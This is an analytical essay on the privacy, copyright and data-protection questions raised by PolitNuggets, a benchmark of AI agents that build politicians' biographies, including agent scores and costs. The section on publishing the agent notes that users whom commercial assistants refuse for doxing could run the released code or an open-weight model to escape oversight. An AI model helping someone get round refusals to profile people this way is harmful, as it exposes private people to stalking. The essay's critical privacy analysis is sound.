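The agent found every relative but missed seven of the 18 career entries, including his time as a special adviser at the foreign ministry. It found 78% of all the facts at least in part, but only 71% (20 of 28) when the relatives are excluded. These figures cover one man and include facts that Wikipedia already had, so they are not the benchmark's main score. In this example, including the relatives overstated how well the agent reconstructed his political career. Removing them would have protected eight people and made the test harder.

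Political scientists have a reason to record officials' relatives, because they study how power passes through families. A benchmark could support this research by naming only relatives who held office themselves. For everyone else, a yes-or-no field could record whether a parent or sibling had held national office.

Deleting the field from the template would not be enough, because the reference answers grow as agents find new facts. If an agent volunteered a daughter's name, the language model that judges the evidence could add it to those answers. The judge is also told to choose "likely true" if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, which is a poor standard for deciding who someone's children are. The designer would have to give the judge the same list of permitted fields as the agent, and could deduct marks for anything outside it.

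### A celebrity dataset that included the critics of surveillance

PolitNuggets starts from a list of offices. Microsoft researchers used a much looser rule for MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset they released in 2016 to help others train and test face recognition. They took the 100,000 most prominent people from a knowledge base's list of a million "celebrities" and collected about 10 million photographs of these people from the web without asking them.

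In 2019, the artist and researcher Adam Harvey examined the dataset for MegaPixels, a project on where face datasets come from and who uses them. Many of the "celebrities" were journalists, artists, academics or activists who needed an online presence for their work. They included prominent critics of surveillance and a former US trade commissioner who had worked on consumer privacy. Under *Gertz*, some would have been public figures on the subjects they campaigned about, but that status would hardly have covered using their faces to train recognition software.

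Microsoft withdrew the dataset that year, after the *Financial Times* reported on it. The company told the newspaper that the site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left. By then, researchers at companies including IBM, Alibaba and the Chinese surveillance suppliers SenseTime and Megvii had used the photographs. Other people had made copies and cleaned-up versions, which stayed online. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found that researchers kept using the dataset and its derivatives after the withdrawal.

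The Microsoft researchers measured prominence, and anyone who writes or speaks in public can become prominent enough for a database. Starting from a list of offices makes it less likely that a benchmark will include people who never held office, because the designer can check whether each person held the post. The designer still has to check before release, since later corrections won't reach copies people have already made.

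### Officials can be in danger too

Public officials also have privacy to lose, and some face more danger than the average person. On 14 June 2025, a gunman dressed as a police officer went to the homes of two Minnesota state lawmakers. He killed Melissa Hortman and her husband, and wounded John Hoffman and his wife. According to court filings, investigators found notebooks with the names of dozens of officials and a list of people-search websites.

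New Jersey had already changed its law after a similar attack. In July 2020, a man who had compiled a dossier on the federal judge Esther Salas, including her address, went to her home, where he killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounded her husband. The resulting law, Daniel's Law, lets current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators demand that others stop publishing their home addresses and unlisted telephone numbers. It also covers close relatives who live with them.

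Daniel's Law does not protect legislators as such, but two proposals would change that. The New Jersey Senate's *NJ S562* (2026) would withhold the home addresses of elected officials and candidates. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, describes a bill, introduced in response to the Minnesota attack, that would add state legislators to the law.

A dispute over a police director's address shows how a report can include a useful fact about an official and leave out the dangerous detail. Charles Kratovil, a local journalist, learned that the director of police in New Brunswick was registered to vote in Cape May, two hours' drive away. He wanted to publish the exact address in a story about whether the director lived too far away to do his job. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that the address related to a matter of public concern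 but still upheld Daniel's Law as applied to Kratovil. The lower courts had made clear that he could name the town, which was all readers needed to judge the commute.

Kratovil had a specific story that made the director's home relevant. A benchmark uses the same fields for hundreds of people without a story about any of them, so the case for including their addresses is much weaker, even if only the town is given.

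Daniel's Law may not survive a First Amendment challenge. A federal trial court upheld it in April 2026 as applied to fundraising organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). In August, however, the state's Supreme Court ruled that a business can owe damages even if it did not act intentionally, recklessly or negligently. A business that does not comply with a request within ten business days faces damages of at least $1,000 per violation, according to the New Jersey Globe's *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel’s Law imposes liability without proof of fault*. The justices left the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether such strict liability violates the First Amendment.

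Free-speech experts think the August ruling probably doomed New Jersey's Daniel's Law (Law360, *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*). The Third Circuit has refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits against data brokers (Law360, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*). In October 2026, the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version. That law differed from other states' laws partly because officials could sue without first asking a business to remove their data (Smalley, 2026, *Court strikes down West Virginia law*). New Jersey requires officials to ask first, so its law could still fare better.

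A benchmark designer can choose not to collect addresses without waiting for the courts to decide when a state may punish someone for publishing one. The designer can also leave out relatives' names. In all three attacked households, the gunman shot members of the official's family, and a spouse's name can lead to an address through a property record even if the official's own name does not.

### A deputy minister, field by field

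Suppose a benchmark includes an invented politician, Marta Klein, who was deputy transport minister of a European country from March 2015 to June 2019. A search agent returns the following facts about her.

| Field | What the agent found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Deputy minister responsible for road contracts | Include |
| Dates | Month of appointment and departure; a year without work in 2022 | Include the dates in office, leave out the year without work |
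| Education | A degree in civil engineering; the name of her primary school | Include the degree, leave out the school |
| Party | The party she represented in parliament; a rival party's petition she signed as a student | Include the party she represented, leave out the petition |
| Spouse | His name, and his ownership of a paving company that won ministry contracts | Include the conflict of interest without his name |
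| Home | A street address in the capital | Leave out |
| Health | Three months' absence in 2017; a charity run that suggests cancer treatment | Include the absence, leave out the suspected illness |

An official's post and the dates she held it are easy to justify including, because they establish who was responsible for which contracts. Her degree bears on her qualifications for the job, but her primary school doesn't, and including it could help a stranger answer a security question on one of her accounts.

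Political opinions get special protection under European data law, but Klein made her party public by standing as its candidate. By contrast, an agent that infers her private sympathies from the petition is profiling her beliefs rather than her public role, and it could be wrong, since she may have signed as a favor to a friend.

The spouse is the hardest case. Voters should know that the ministry paid a company belonging to the deputy minister's husband. The EU Court of Justice's solution would be to write "spouse: owner of a paving company" and omit his name. That protects his identity from someone reading a government website, but a search agent could look up which paving companies won contracts and find the owner in a company register. Omitting the company's name slows this search but doesn't prevent it, and makes the answer harder to check. If an official inquiry had examined the contracts,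 the husband would have a public role in that matter, and the benchmark could name the company and cite the inquiry's report. Without an inquiry, a cautious designer would keep only the general description or drop the field.

The health of the most senior officials can be an exception. François Mitterrand hid his cancer for most of his presidency of France, and in *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights found that a lasting ban on his doctor's book about it violated freedom of expression. A deputy minister's illness rarely matters that much to the public. Klein's absence matters a little, because somebody else must have approved road contracts for those three months. The benchmark could include a question about who approved them, which would test the agent's searching just as well without asking it to find her diagnosis.

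## What an officials-only benchmark prevents and what it does not

A benchmark about people can do harm in four ways:

- It can expose its subjects by publishing facts about them in one place.
- It can expose bystanders who appear in the same material, such as a minister's children.
- Its designers can publish a working agent, which other people can then use on anyone they like.
- It can give developers a score to improve, so that later models become better at finding facts about people in general.

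Limiting a benchmark to public officials mainly keeps private people from becoming its subjects. Zhu's PolitNuggets benchmark publishes more than 10,000 facts about 400 politicians, or roughly 25 each. If it covered 400 private people instead, anyone could now download a file of their jobs, schools and relatives. The restriction prevents that regardless of how people later use the benchmark.

Limiting the benchmark to officials does very little to protect bystanders, because the biographies name relatives whether or not those relatives have a public role. The entry on Erik Solheim names eight relatives. If the average were only four, the dataset's 400 entries would name 1,600 relatives.

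The officials-only restriction does not apply to the agent or the score, so it would reduce the risk to private people that Zhu warns about only if an agent developed on officials worked badly on everyone else. Zhu did not set out to test this, but his results give some evidence about it.

### What the scores show

Zhu calculates F1 at two levels. At the event level, an agent must get the role, organisation and years right. The stricter level also requires the exact title and the months, though the end date can be off by a month. The table gives event-level results for facts missing from Wikipedia. Gemini Deep Research is a Google product, and the other rows show Zhu's own agent running on different models.

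| Agent | Wikipedia text supplied | F1, US | F1, other countries | Precision, US / other | Recall, US / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | Yes | 0.768 | 0.712 | 0.890 / 0.872 | 0.703 / 0.620 |
| Grok 4 Fast | No | 0.766 | 0.708 | 0.898 / 0.864 | 0.691 / 0.614 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 0.638 | 0.679 | 0.896 / 0.867 | 0.529 / 0.579 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.841 / 0.813 | 0.580 / 0.513 |
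| Qwen3 225B | Yes | 0.499 | 0.440 | 0.816 / 0.760 | 0.383 / 0.310 |
| Qwen3 80B | Yes | 0.510 | 0.412 | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.389 / 0.276 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Yes | 0.778 | 0.701 | 0.912 / 0.892 | 0.678 / 0.577 |

Most private people have no Wikipedia article, so the runs without one are the most relevant to them. Without the article, Grok scored almost the same but needed about 30% more search steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed a third more.

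This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the article never contained the scored facts and could help only by suggesting where to look. The comparison shows that an agent can work out where to look for facts about a politician without an encyclopedia article. But parliamentary records and decades of news coverage were still online, so it doesn't show that the agent could manage without them.

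The results outside the United States are a rough test of what happens when sources are harder to find and read. Grok's F1 fell by about 7% and the smaller Qwen model's by 19%. Zhu mentions drops of up to about 40% in his introduction, but the largest fall in F1 among the agents in his results is 19%. When given the Wikipedia text, Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better abroad than in the United States, though the difference could be due to chance.

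The two groups of politicians also held different offices, with the Americans serving in Congress and the others in cabinets as far back as 1966. Still, if scattered sources in many languages lower a good agent's score by only 7%, they are unlikely to hide an ordinary person from it completely.

The agents missed many facts but reported fairly few false ones. On US politicians, Grok without the Wikipedia text found 69% of the known facts, and about 90% of the facts it reported were correct. Its F1 was only 0.506 on the stricter measure.

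None of these gaps would protect a private person much. A stalker looking for someone's workplace doesn't need their exact job title or the month they started, and a blackmailer needs only one damaging fact. Zhu collected these results between September and November 2025 with fast, inexpensive models, and left out the largest ones because of their price. Newer or more expensive models would probably miss less.

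### Why rewarding little-documented facts matters

PolitNuggets scores only facts missing from a politician's encyclopedia article, so an agent has to find information that appears in few places, often in passing and sometimes only in the local language. A test of the best-known facts about each politician would do little to encourage better profiling, because an agent could do well by reading that one article.

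Most facts about a private person appear in brief mentions in small sources. Nobody has written an article about a dental nurse, for example, but a school newsletter, a charity's list of volunteers and a local paper may each mention her once. To build a profile, an agent would have to guess which small sources might exist, search with the details it already had and recognise her in a brief mention. It would need the same skills to find out which primary school a minister attended.

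The scoring method also encourages agents to keep searching. Zhu adds newly found facts to the reference answers, so an agent can always raise its score by finding one more supported fact about the person.

Zhu hopes that the benchmark will help with "improving real-world agentic systems", and he examines which abilities predict a high score. The best predictors include accurate extraction from short passages, reliable use of tools and good reading of languages other than English. A developer who improved these abilities would also make the model better at profiling private people, since none of them is specific to politics.

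PolitNuggets probably contributes little to that progress. Companies already want better search agents for commercial reasons, and Zhu names several other benchmarks that reward finding obscure information, such as BrowseComp. But unlike general search tests, PolitNuggets rewards agents for piecing together one person's life, so developers who optimise for it would be working on the ability that most affects privacy.

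### Why the skill may transfer only partly

Officials appear in sources that ordinary people don't. In its first round of searches on Solheim, the agent went to Wikipedia and the websites of the Norwegian government and parliament. The newspaper fact box that listed his early schools existed because he was a well-known politician. Of the main sources in that run, a typical office worker would appear only on LinkedIn, which supplied some of his later jobs.

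Models also have some information about officials before they search. When Zhu had Grok write biographies without searching, it scored 0.216 for US politicians and 0.188 for the others. Models that scored higher on this test also tended to do better as agents, and he suggests that the stored information helps them choose search terms and distinguish people with the same name. He compared only a few models, so the pattern is tentative. A model will usually have no such information about a private person.

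The agent's tools are also limited. It can search the web, open pages and save passages, but it has no tool for querying commercial databases or guessing the addresses of unlisted web pages, which were among the methods that Paleka and colleagues' agent used on volunteers. Someone who ran Zhu's agent unchanged on a private person might get little more than an incomplete CV.

These are good reasons to expect lower scores on private persons, but the skill may still transfer. In the volunteer studies, other search agents found a great deal about people who had never held office. It is still unknown how much worse an agent built for officials would do on private persons, or whether adding a few tools would close the gap.

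### What it costs

Zhu spent about $3,750 on outside services for the whole project, or $9.38 for each of the 400 politicians. That covered development and testing as well as the biographies. His agent wrote up to six biographies per politician, using different models and with or without the Wikipedia text, and the models then wrote eight more from saved material.

The searches cost about $300, or a tenth of a cent each, and retrieving pages cost another $50. The remaining $3,400, about 91% of the total, went mainly to language models, so the cost of profiling a person depends mostly on the price of those models.

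Running a finished agent costs even less. In their companion study of political biographies, Zhu and colleagues put the cost of searching and summarising at about $0.15 per official. At that price, running the agent on every adult in a town of 20,000 adults would cost $3,000, less than Zhu spent on his experiments.

The 15-cent price is for profiling officials. Profiling other people could cost more if they are harder to find and the agent searches longer, or less if it gives up early. The price also excludes converting the result into a structured record, which Zhu and colleagues report cost about 13 cents per person in a test on Chinese officials. Even at ten times the combined 28 cents, a profile would cost $2.80, close to what Chen and colleagues report for their agent. Restricting the benchmark to officials does not change these prices.

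### Publishing the agent or withholding it

Zhu published his agent's code along with the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also released an open-source version of their system, partly so that others could adapt it to other tasks. Someone who wanted to profile a private person would have to change very little. The instructions for the Supervisor and the Searcher do not mention politics. The political content is mostly in the query template, where a user could type any name and delete a few words.

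Paleka and colleagues withheld their agent, a decision 爱范儿 attributes to the risk of misuse. The agent is more dangerous than Zhu's because it can use paid databases and is meant to find private information such as relationships and home addresses. Antipov notes that it had no access to closed government or corporate systems. Anyone who obtained the code and paid for the same services could therefore do much of what the researchers did.

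Zhu can reasonably reply that his code added little to what the public already had. Gemini Deep Research, which anyone could use through Google, scored about the same as his agent. Chen and colleagues have described another agent in detail, and so have Lin and colleagues. The operators in Anthropic's misuse cases built profiling tools with Claude without needing a political science benchmark.

But Lin and colleagues point out that mainstream commercial assistants often decline requests that resemble doxing, even when the technology could fulfill them. Gemini Deep Research produced biographies of Zhu's politicians but refused to profile any of 30 consenting researchers in tests by Chen and colleagues. It may treat politicians differently, or Google may have changed it between the tests. Either way, a user it refused could run Zhu's code instead, so the code is most useful to the people refusals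 are meant to stop.

The model inside the agent could still refuse, and the company that runs it could ban the account. To avoid this, a user could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without company oversight. The two open-weight Qwen models that Zhu tested scored far below Grok, so in late 2025 avoiding oversight meant getting a much worse profile. That disadvantage shrinks whenever someone releases a better open model, and the published code will work with the new model too.

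Publication also has benefits. Political scientists use officials' careers to study who gets into power and how authoritarian leaders share it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that turning an existing biography into data costs $6.25 per official with a trained assistant and $0.13 with the best model. For a database of 4,000 Chinese leaders, that is $25,000 compared with $520. High costs have led researchers to favour countries where information is easy to get, and have left some datasets out of date. Cheaper tools would help scholars with small budgets study other countries, and could help journalists spot ministers who later joined companies they had regulated.

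Withholding code makes results harder to check. Because Paleka and colleagues kept their agent private, other teams cannot rerun it to see whether it matches investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Withholding code also only delays copying, since a skilled programmer could build something similar from published descriptions. Zhu's paper prints its main instructions in full, so withholding the code alone would have hidden little.

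On balance, Paleka and colleagues were right to withhold an agent designed to uncover private lives. Zhu's decision to release his agent is easier to defend, because it has weaker tools and a clear scholarly use, but the restriction to officials does nothing to justify it. He could have published the reference answers and scoring instructions, and supplied the agent to researchers on request. Other teams could then have tested their own agents, though they would have had to ask for his to repeat his results. A cautious designer would start that way, because code can't be recalled once it is released.

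### Testing one agent on both groups

Neither Zhu nor Paleka and colleagues scored the same agent on both officials and consenting private persons, so readers cannot tell from their results how an agent's scores differ between the two groups. The two studies also differed in which agents they used, which facts the agents had to find and how answers were judged.

Researchers could make a direct comparison at little cost by running Zhu's agent on 89 volunteers, the number who completed the questionnaire for Paleka and colleagues. At $0.15 per person, the searching and summarising would cost about $13. Most of the expense would come from recruiting the volunteers and protecting their data.

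Eighty-nine volunteers would be enough to detect a fairly small difference in average F1 between private people and politicians. The statistics Zhu reports imply that Grok's scores for individual politicians had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If scores for private people varied as much, comparing the 89 volunteers with Zhu's 189 scored politicians from outside the US would measure the difference to within about 0.05. With only seven volunteers, the number in the comparison with private investigators, the margin would be about 0.15.

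The researchers would need to use the same kind of reference answers for volunteers and officials. Volunteers can list jobs that left no trace online, but the reference answers for officials contain only facts that some agent has already found. The agent would therefore seem worse at researching volunteers even if it searched equally well for both groups. The researchers could recruit some former officials and have everyone fill in the same form about their jobs and education before the search begins.

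Testing several models would also be important, because the average gap does not show whether progress on officials carries over to private persons. Suppose every model scored 0.3 lower on volunteers, but the models that did best on officials also did best on volunteers. Developers who raised their PolitNuggets scores would then probably be building better profilers of private persons too, but safety testers could use officials as a stand-in to check new models for this risk and would need to expose fewer volunteers. If the models ranked quite differently in the two groups, the restriction to officials would limit the harm more than it now appears to, but testers could infer little from a high PolitNuggets score about the danger to anyone else.

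## Copyright and website terms for saved web pages

Other people own the copyright in many of the web pages that Zhu saved and published with PolitNuggets. Copyright law treats copying a page, keeping the copy, and giving it to others as separate acts. Research exceptions usually permit copying and keeping more clearly than sharing.

Copyright covers the wording and pictures on a page but not the facts. A benchmark's reference answers are facts, such as the year a politician became a minister, so they cause few copyright problems, although the EU also protects some databases. Works by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States, which helps with sharing official biographies of members of Congress. Wikipedia lets people copy its text if they credit it and keep the same licence. News pages are harder to share because publishers charge for them, sometimes years after publication.

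### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no specific exception for text mining. Researchers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts decide by weighing four factors. A public archive of full news pages does well on some of them and badly on others:

- Purpose of the use: checking a benchmark is non-commercial and differs from reading the news, but anyone who downloads the archive can also just read the articles.
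- Nature of the work: news reports are published and largely factual, so they get less protection than novels.
- Amount copied: the archive contains whole pages.
- Effect on the market: publishers sell access to old articles and license them to AI companies. One archive may cost them little, but courts also consider what would happen if many people did the same.

In the two closest precedents, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found fair use even though the defendants had copied entire books. Much depended on how much text the public could read. *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned university libraries that had pooled scans of more than ten million works. Anyone could search the scans, but the results showed only page numbers and the number of matches. The libraries showed full texts only to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print. In *Authors Guild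 v. Google* (2015), Google had scanned more than 20 million books and showed searchers snippets of about an eighth of a page. It permanently blocked parts of each book so that nobody could assemble a usable copy.

The same court ruled against the Internet Archive in 2024, a non-profit library that had scanned whole books and lent out the digital copies. The judges accepted that the lending was non-commercial but found that the copies replaced the publishers' own e-books. An archive of complete news pages looks more like the Internet Archive's full copies than Google's snippets.

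An older ruling, *Field v. Google* (2006), is more favorable to saved pages. A writer sued because Google's search results linked to saved copies of his web pages. A trial judge in Nevada found fair use, partly because the copies helped readers when the original page was unavailable. The writer also knew he could use a tag to stop Google from offering the copies, but chose not to. Research archives usually don't give publishers a similar way to opt out.

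Recent AI rulings mostly concern what companies did with copies internally. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a California judge found that the company could train models on books and scan printed books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered little evidence of lost sales, but warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* that using Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. None of these companies had released its copies to the public, so even the favourable rulings would give little support to a researcher who posts news pages.

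### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information. Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies, with suitable security, to verify their results. Raue (2019) argues in *Rechtssicherheit für datengestützte Forschung* that researchers' right to read therefore now includes a right to mine. Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies, but copyright owners can opt out, and users may keep copies only as long as the mining requires.

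Neither article permits publishing the copies. The directive's preamble leaves peer review and joint research to an older, optional exception, which member states have adopted in different ways.

A pending case may clarify Article 4. The Hungarian publisher Like Company has sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU Court of Justice, gave his opinion in November 2026. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he thinks Article 4 generally covers AI training, as long as developers avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. He sees limits when a chatbot retrieves press articles live and retells them. He also thinks that training is not an "online use" of press articles, over which EU publishers have a separate right. Offering full articles for download looks much more like an online use. The Court often follows such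 opinions but does not have to.

### Germany's limited sharing and the LAION case

Section 60d of Germany's Copyright Act expressly lets non-commercial researchers share their copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work. They must end this access when the joint research or the check is over. The 2018 wording, which HTW Berlin reproduces, allowed the same sharing but required researchers to delete their own copies at the end of the project. Since a 2021 amendment, they may keep the copies securely for as long as they need them for research or verification.

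Section 44b, Germany's version of Article 4, is stricter about keeping copies. The English text on juris requires users to delete copies once they no longer need them for mining.

*Kneschke v. LAION* concerns both sections. LAION, a German non-profit association, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description, which developers can use to train image generators. It downloaded the images in 2021 to check that the descriptions matched. One was a preview, from a stock agency's website, of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, who sued over the download.

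The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) rejected his appeal in December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), sections 44b and 60d both justified the download. The agency's site had banned automated programs, but an opt-out under section 44b must be machine-readable, and the court found that the ban was not. It also ruled that creating the dataset counted as research even though companies could use it.

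CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a summary by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes LAION's dataset as links, descriptions and other metadata. Because LAION published no images, the Hamburg ruling supports a team that saves news pages, analyses them and publishes the links, but gives little support to one that publishes the pages.

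The ruling is not final. The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026 and is due to decide on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) considers it likely that the court will refer the case to the EU Court of Justice.

According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued at the hearing that data mining means evaluating large quantities of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. If Kneschke wins on this point, a search agent that opens a page to find one date in a minister's career might not be mining either. In that case, the researcher would need a different exception to save the page.

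### The United Kingdom's bar on passing copies on

Under Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the research is non-commercial. The copy must normally acknowledge the source. The government's legislation website lists no outstanding changes to the section.

Under the same section, a researcher infringes copyright by transferring the copy to anyone else without the owner's permission, or by using it for another purpose. Emailing saved articles to a journal's reviewer would therefore fall outside the exception, although German law would allow it. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) calls the provision "very narrowly circumscribed".

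### PolitNuggets' fair-use statement

Zhu writes that PolitNuggets follows "fair-use principles for research" and releases only the saved material "necessary for replication". Fair use is an American defence, but Zhu works at the University of Hong Kong. Section 38 of Hong Kong's Copyright Ordinance permits fair dealing for research or private study, although Hong Kong courts weigh much the same four factors as American courts. Zhu has a good case that his own copying for a non-commercial study is fair.

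Publishing the pages is harder to defend. Under section 38, someone who copies for other researchers is not dealing fairly if they know that several people will receive substantially the same material at about the same time and for the same purpose. A public dataset supplies the same pages to everyone who downloads it, including people not doing research. In 2024, the Ordinance had no specific exception for text and data mining, and Hong Kong's government proposed adding one in a consultation on copyright and AI.

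Copyright law applies country by country, and Zhu put the data on Hugging Face, an American platform. Whatever Hong Kong's rules allow, a publisher could object under US law, or under the law of a country where people download the pages.

Zhu is only partly right that the full pages are necessary. For the 400 politicians, the full pages his best agent retrieved contain roughly 120 million tokens, compared with 12 million in the passages it saved. Other researchers need the full pages to repeat the experiment in which models wrote biographies from them, and readers can use them to see what the agent overlooked. But checking a scored fact requires only the passages, which Zhu's own judging model used. Even with the full pages, researchers cannot reproduce the original searches, and Zhu acknowledges that results may shift as search engines and the web change.

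He could have released the passages and links publicly and given the full pages only to researchers repeating that experiment. Xie and colleagues' benchmark on companies links to an average of 3.2 web addresses for each answer. Linking avoids most of the copyright problem, but readers can check an answer only while the cited pages stay online.

### Website terms, paywalls and robots.txt

Website terms can bind a researcher as a contract only if the researcher accepted them. US courts usually look for clear notice and some act of acceptance, such as opening an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit a company from collecting public pages while logged out.

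In some countries, website terms cannot prohibit research copying, even if the researcher accepted them. A contract cannot override the rights in Article 3, section 60d or section 29A. Article 4 has no such protection. Neither does US fair use, so a researcher whose subscription agreement prohibits text mining may break the agreement even if copyright law permits the copying.

If a page is behind a paywall, a researcher has lawful access through a university subscription but not through a stolen password. Separate laws forbid breaking technical locks. In the United States, someone who breaks one may be liable even if the later copying would have been fair use.

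Websites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The file is not a contract, and under the technical standard for these files, RFC 9309 (2022), its rules do not control who is authorised to access a page. Ignoring the file is therefore not automatically illegal. However, the file can have legal force in the EU, where a publisher may use it to opt out under Article 4. This opt-out does not affect research organisations that rely on Article 3.

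Zhu's agents retrieved pages through two commercial services, Jina and Exa, so he may never have visited many of the websites or seen their terms. That makes it harder to argue that he accepted those terms, but it does not change who owns the copyright.

A team that saves pages should also save each site's terms and robots.txt file on the same day. Kneschke's case depended partly on whether a notice was machine-readable in the second half of 2021, which was hard to establish years later.

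### Five thousand news pages under three legal systems

Suppose a university team saves 5,000 news pages about former ministers for a non-commercial benchmark. Anyone can read 4,000 of them for free, and the team reaches the other 1,000 through the university's subscriptions. The table shows how the team would probably fare if it did all its work in one country.

| What the team wants to do | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
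|---|---|---|---|
| Save and analyse the pages | Probably fair use | Permitted | Permitted, normally with acknowledgement |
| Keep them to verify results | Probably fair use if access is restricted | Permitted with suitable security | Permitted for further computational analysis |
| Share them with a partner university | Uncertain, but easier to defend with strict access limits | Permitted for a defined group until the joint research ends | Needs the publishers' permission |
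| Send them to a reviewer | Good fair-use argument | Permitted until the check ends | Needs the publishers' permission |
| Post them for anyone to download | Weak fair-use argument | Needs the publishers' permission | Needs the publishers' permission |

The 1,000 subscription pages are riskiest in the United States, where the contract may forbid text mining. Publishing them would also most obviously cost publishers money. If the publishers had registered those articles in time, and a court treated each as a separate work, the usual minimum statutory damages of $750 per work would total $750,000. US law waives these damages for university employees who reasonably believed their copying was fair use. But the waiver refers to reproducing a work, so it may not help a team that also distributed the pages.

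In Germany, the team could give the pages to its partner and the reviewer, but would have to withdraw their access afterwards. In the United Kingdom, it could send the reviewer the 5,000 web addresses and its code. The reviewer could then save the pages again under section 29A, but would need a subscription for 1,000 of them and could not recover any pages that the publishers had since deleted. In all three countries, copyright law would allow the team to publish the facts it had extracted with links to the articles, but data-protection law may still restrict what it publishes about the people named in them.

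## Data protection and research ethics

Copyright gives publishers some control over copies of their pages, and data protection law gives some control to the people named on those pages, including people who never approved the content. Researchers who release personal data often argue that anyone may collect and republish it because it was already public. Two well-known datasets released on that argument later went offline.

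### Two releases of "public" data

In September 2008, sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire class year of students at an unnamed university. The dataset, Tastes, Ties, and Time, included the students' ethnicity, home state, degree subject, political views and friendships. The team had removed names, and anyone who wanted the data had to describe their project and promise not to identify anybody.

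Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, explains how he worked out the university within days, without opening the dataset:

1. The codebook, which anyone could download, described a private, mixed college with 1,640 students in the year. Elsewhere, the team had mentioned New England. A college directory listed seven places that fitted.
2. The codebook also listed the students' degree subjects, and only Harvard offered all of them.
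3. In a recorded talk, the lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, described how students chose groups of friends to live with, which matched Harvard's housing system.

Zimmer did not try to identify any students. But the codebook showed that Wyoming, Montana and three other states had one student each, so anyone who knew the student from Wyoming could have looked up that person's politics.

Kaufman, one of the sociologists who collected students' Facebook profiles, argued that a researcher taking notes in a public square needs nobody's consent, and that the team had used nothing "not otherwise available on Facebook". Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees only whoever passes by, and cannot see their political views or sexual interests. The team had worked from a list of names and saved the profiles year after year. Their assistants also belonged to the university's Facebook network, so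 they could probably open profiles that students had hidden from everyone outside it. The team suspended access to the dataset within two weeks of its release and never restored it, according to Bit By Bit's *Tastes, Ties, and Time*.

In May 2016, Emil Kirkegaard, a master's student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, ages, sexual preferences and answers to personal questions. When someone asked whether he had anonymised the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public" (Zimmer, 2016, *Wired Editorial*).

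Kirkegaard's own explanation, in Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), shows that the data was only partly public. A visitor had to log in and answer the same question to see a user's answer. The researchers kept the usernames partly because they had forgotten to collect the profile texts and might want to go back for them. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist, claimed in a tweet that he could link over 10,000 users' sexual preferences to their real names with 90% accuracy, according to Motherboard's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published*. The tweet is weaker evidence than a published test would be. The repository removed the user file after its own review, then closed the whole project when OkCupid complained of copyright infringement.

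The students had shared some of their profiles with people on their campus, and the daters had shared their answers with other daters. PolitNuggets more plausibly uses public information, because most of its sources are open to everyone and its subjects held office. However, European courts have allowed limits on republishing even information that anyone could lawfully read.

### Lawful sources and unlawful copies

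The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person and has no general exception for public information. Whoever decides why and how to use the data, called the "controller", must justify that use.

The EU Court of Justice had already taken this approach under an older law in *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed official notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because the government had ordered the notices' publication, but upheld his complaint against Google. The Court agreed that Google needed its own justification for listing the pages, even though the information was already online and Google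 had not altered it.

Even if a newspaper was entitled to name a minister's daughter in 1998, a benchmark designer is not necessarily entitled to add her name to a dataset today.

*Satakunnan Markkinapörssi and Satamedia v. Finland* (2017) concerned the republication of public data on a large scale. Finnish law makes people's taxable income public. Two companies collected the figures from tax offices and, in 2002, printed those of 1.2 million people, about a third of Finland's taxpayers. They also ran a service that returned a person's tax details to anyone who texted the name. The Finnish authorities banned both the text service and publication on that scale, and the companies complained that this violated their freedom of expression.

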